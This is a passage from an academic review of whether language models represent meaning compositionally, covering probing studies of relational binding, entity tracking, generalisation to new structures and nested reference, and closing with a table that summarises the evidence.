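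*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) discusses a case in which the correct answer conflicts with a stereotype. A text links the nurse with Singapore and the chief executive with Canada, and adds that the person living in Canada is female. If the model keeps track of what the text says, its internal states should link "chief executive" with "female", whereas a model relying on common associations would link it with "male".

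The paper describes a subspace, a set of directions in the model's internal states, that encodes which entities and attributes belong together. The subspace's position shifts from one text to another, but correcting for the shift makes a mapping from one text fit others better. Shuffling parts of the discourse also left the subspace's overall structure stable. A linear probe trained on one text could therefore fail on another even if the model encoded the links similarly in both.

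Propositional probes make more specific predictions than a probe that labels a whole sentence as true or false, because each part of a predicted fact can be wrong on its own. But the researcher has to show that the model links the parts. If a probe decodes "nurse" and "Singapore" and the researcher's procedure joins them, the result is compatible with a model that represents only which words occur.

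#### Entities that change

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether models update their information about things as a text describes changes to them. Some of their texts list the initial contents of several beakers, as in "the first beaker has 2 green", and then describe what happens to them. For each beaker, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over the eight tokens that describe its initial contents. To predict the beaker's final contents, the probe compared this average with vectors for descriptions of possible contents and chose the best match.

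This location makes the test more demanding because the eight tokens name the initial contents, so a probe that read only those words would be wrong whenever the contents had changed. The states at these positions could include information about the changes because the models were T5 and BART, whose encoders let each token attend to later ones. A similar test used texts about rooms and objects to probe for properties and for relations between objects.

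Marro classes the results as moderate. Wu and colleagues cite them as evidence that language models represent something like dynamic semantics, the kind of theory Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed for the man-in-the-park example.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested language models by their predictions instead of with probing classifiers, and the results were less favourable than those of earlier probes on simple procedural texts. The paper concludes that the models either failed to capture the state of the world or did not use it. Giving models access to the state during training improved both their tracking and the text they generated.

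Newer models require different linking assumptions because attention in most of them reaches only backwards. The tokens that describe a beaker's initial contents therefore cannot encode its final contents. The model must either encode the final contents at a later token or combine the relevant information when it is needed. Tang and colleagues' 2026 study of CodeLlama-13B supports the second possibility, since its probes found little sign of a complete record of all the boxes just before the model answered.

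### Unfamiliar structures and nested phrases

Some accounts also make predictions about behaviour. For instance, if a model stores meanings as a list, it should fail on expressions that are not in the list. But success or failure does not establish how the model represents meaning, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) explain with examples from psychology in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. Some animals seemed to recognise whether objects were the same or different, but were responding only to how varied a set of objects was. Conversely, a child may understand something but fail a test of it because she is distracted. Likewise, one component of a neural network may represent a sentence's structure correctly while a later component fails to use it.

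Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, combined a behavioural test with erasure. They trained one small transformer to translate English into Japanese and another to turn English into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". They then tested the models on sentences where such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

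The models got nearly all familiar structures right. With modified indirect objects, accuracy was 47.0% for translation and 55.3% for formulas, and with modified subjects it was almost zero. Kumon and Yanaka found that a subnetwork, a part of each trained model, did much better on its own, reaching 91.4% and 91.2% with modified indirect objects. They used examples of the new structure to choose which connections to keep, so this is not a pure test of generalisation, though their method is designed to prevent the selection itself from learning much of the task.

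Kumon and Yanaka then used LEACE to erase information about how words group into phrases and depend on one another. They conclude that the models and subnetworks used this information, but that the subnetworks also had a way of solving the task without it. They call the solution partly non-compositional. If they are right, good performance on a new structure does not imply that the model followed the grammar throughout. However, LEACE removes only what a linear probe can read, so the subnetworks might also have used grammatical information that LEACE left in place.

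Poor performance on new structures may reflect the training data rather than the type of model. Earlier studies concluded that transformers can use familiar words in new positions but have trouble with new structures. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) object in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that those studies' training data contained many kinds of word but few kinds of structure. They classify structures by how phrases are built, so "a cat" and "the mice" share one kind of structure, while "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" share another.

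Experiments varied the diversity of existing datasets, including more than a hundred versions of one artificial dataset. More diverse data was associated with better generalisation for both words and structures, and adding new ways of building noun phrases helped on a structural test. These results are evidence against the claim that transformers inherently cannot generalise to new structures.

Moisio and colleagues also discuss whether such tests are fair. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a test is fair only if the training set contains every operation with every kind of argument that it takes in the test. Testing a model on sentences with modified subjects would then be unfair if it was trained only on modified objects. Moisio and colleagues consider this definition too strict. The dispute matters because a failure is evidence against an account only if a learner that followed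 the account could have worked out the right answer.

#### Amber's parent's friend

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) tested models on nested phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". Each prompt described six people and who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child. One task was to name the person the phrase referred to, and the other was to write a formula showing how the phrase is built, such as friend(parent(amber)). In some prompts, the answers used arbitrary letters in place of the names and relations.

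Across five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini from 2025, accuracy was 95.0% for formulas and 79.8% for people. The 32 human participants were more accurate for people (82.8%) than for formulas (71.1%), though they saw only the shortest phrases. Evelo and colleagues take this as evidence that language models lack a connection between words and the world.

But the models had difficulty mainly in one condition, naming the person when the answers used arbitrary letters, where accuracy was 66.1%. Since each condition had the same number of questions, the published averages imply an accuracy of about 93.5% for naming people in ordinary English, compared with 96.7% for writing formulas in English. The gap between the two tasks was about 27 percentage points with letters and about 3 in English. The models therefore seem to have had trouble mainly with arbitrary symbols rather than with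 reference in general.

The results are strong evidence against the models using a stored list of phrase meanings, because the answer to "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" depends on relations that the model learned only from the prompt. Accuracy also fell with length roughly as expected if the models processed one relation at a time. If each step had the same independent chance of success, the 93.0% average for phrases with two relations would imply a success rate of 96.4% per step. This predicts 89.7%, 86.5% and 83.4% for three, four and five relations, and the actual averages were 88.2%, 86.0% and 82.4%. Not every model followed this pattern, and one was more accurate with three relations than with two.

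Even if the models worked step by step, they may have done so in their written output. The example in each prompt spelled out the intermediate answers, and the instructions asked for the same format, so a model could write down who Amber's parent was before looking for that person's friend. Researchers would have to probe the model's states before it wrote that step to find out whether it already represented the intermediate answer.

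### Accounts and their remaining defences

The table lists claims about models that these results bear on. The strength of each exclusion holds only for the models and expressions that the researchers tested.

| Account | Prediction | Result | Strength of exclusion | Escape route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a stored list of phrase meanings | It fails on nested phrases about relations it has just been told | 79.8% correct when naming people (Evelo and colleagues) | Strong | The list could still cover common phrases |
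| The model registers which words occur but not their roles | Role probes do no better than suitable baselines | Role probes score above 90 (Marro) | Moderate, if the baselines are lower | Usual roles of nouns, or word order preserved by random layers |
| The distance between sentence vectors measures compositional difference | Distances follow people's judgements | Poor match (Fodor and colleagues) | Moderate | Another measure of distance |
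| "And" and "or" have distinct meanings in the embedding layer | Their symbols form separate groups | They seldom separate fully (Traylor and colleagues) | Moderate, for very small models | A higher layer makes the distinction |
| The model does not compute truth values of complex formulas | Probes cannot tell whether new formulas are equivalent | 98.8% for one type of model (Wu and colleagues) | Strong, for an artificial language | The probe does part of the work |
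| The model has no shared category of downward monotone contexts | Probes fail on types of context absent from their training | 66% to 97% (Jumelet and colleagues) | Strong for most types | The contexts share some other property |
| Sentence vectors record whether a substitution under "wants" preserves meaning | Equivalence is decodable with both kinds of verb present | About 50% (Wu and colleagues) | Weak | Another location or format |
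| The model has a complete record of all boxes just before it answers | Every object's location is decodable there | Below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12 (Tang and colleagues) | Moderate | Another format |
| The model generalises to new structures using grammar alone | It fails once grammatical information is erased | Subnetworks also use another solution (Kumon and Yanaka) | Moderate | Non-linear grammatical information survives erasure |
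| Transformers cannot generalise to new structures | More varied training data does not help | It helps (Moisio and colleagues) | Strong | The added data may make the test structure less new |
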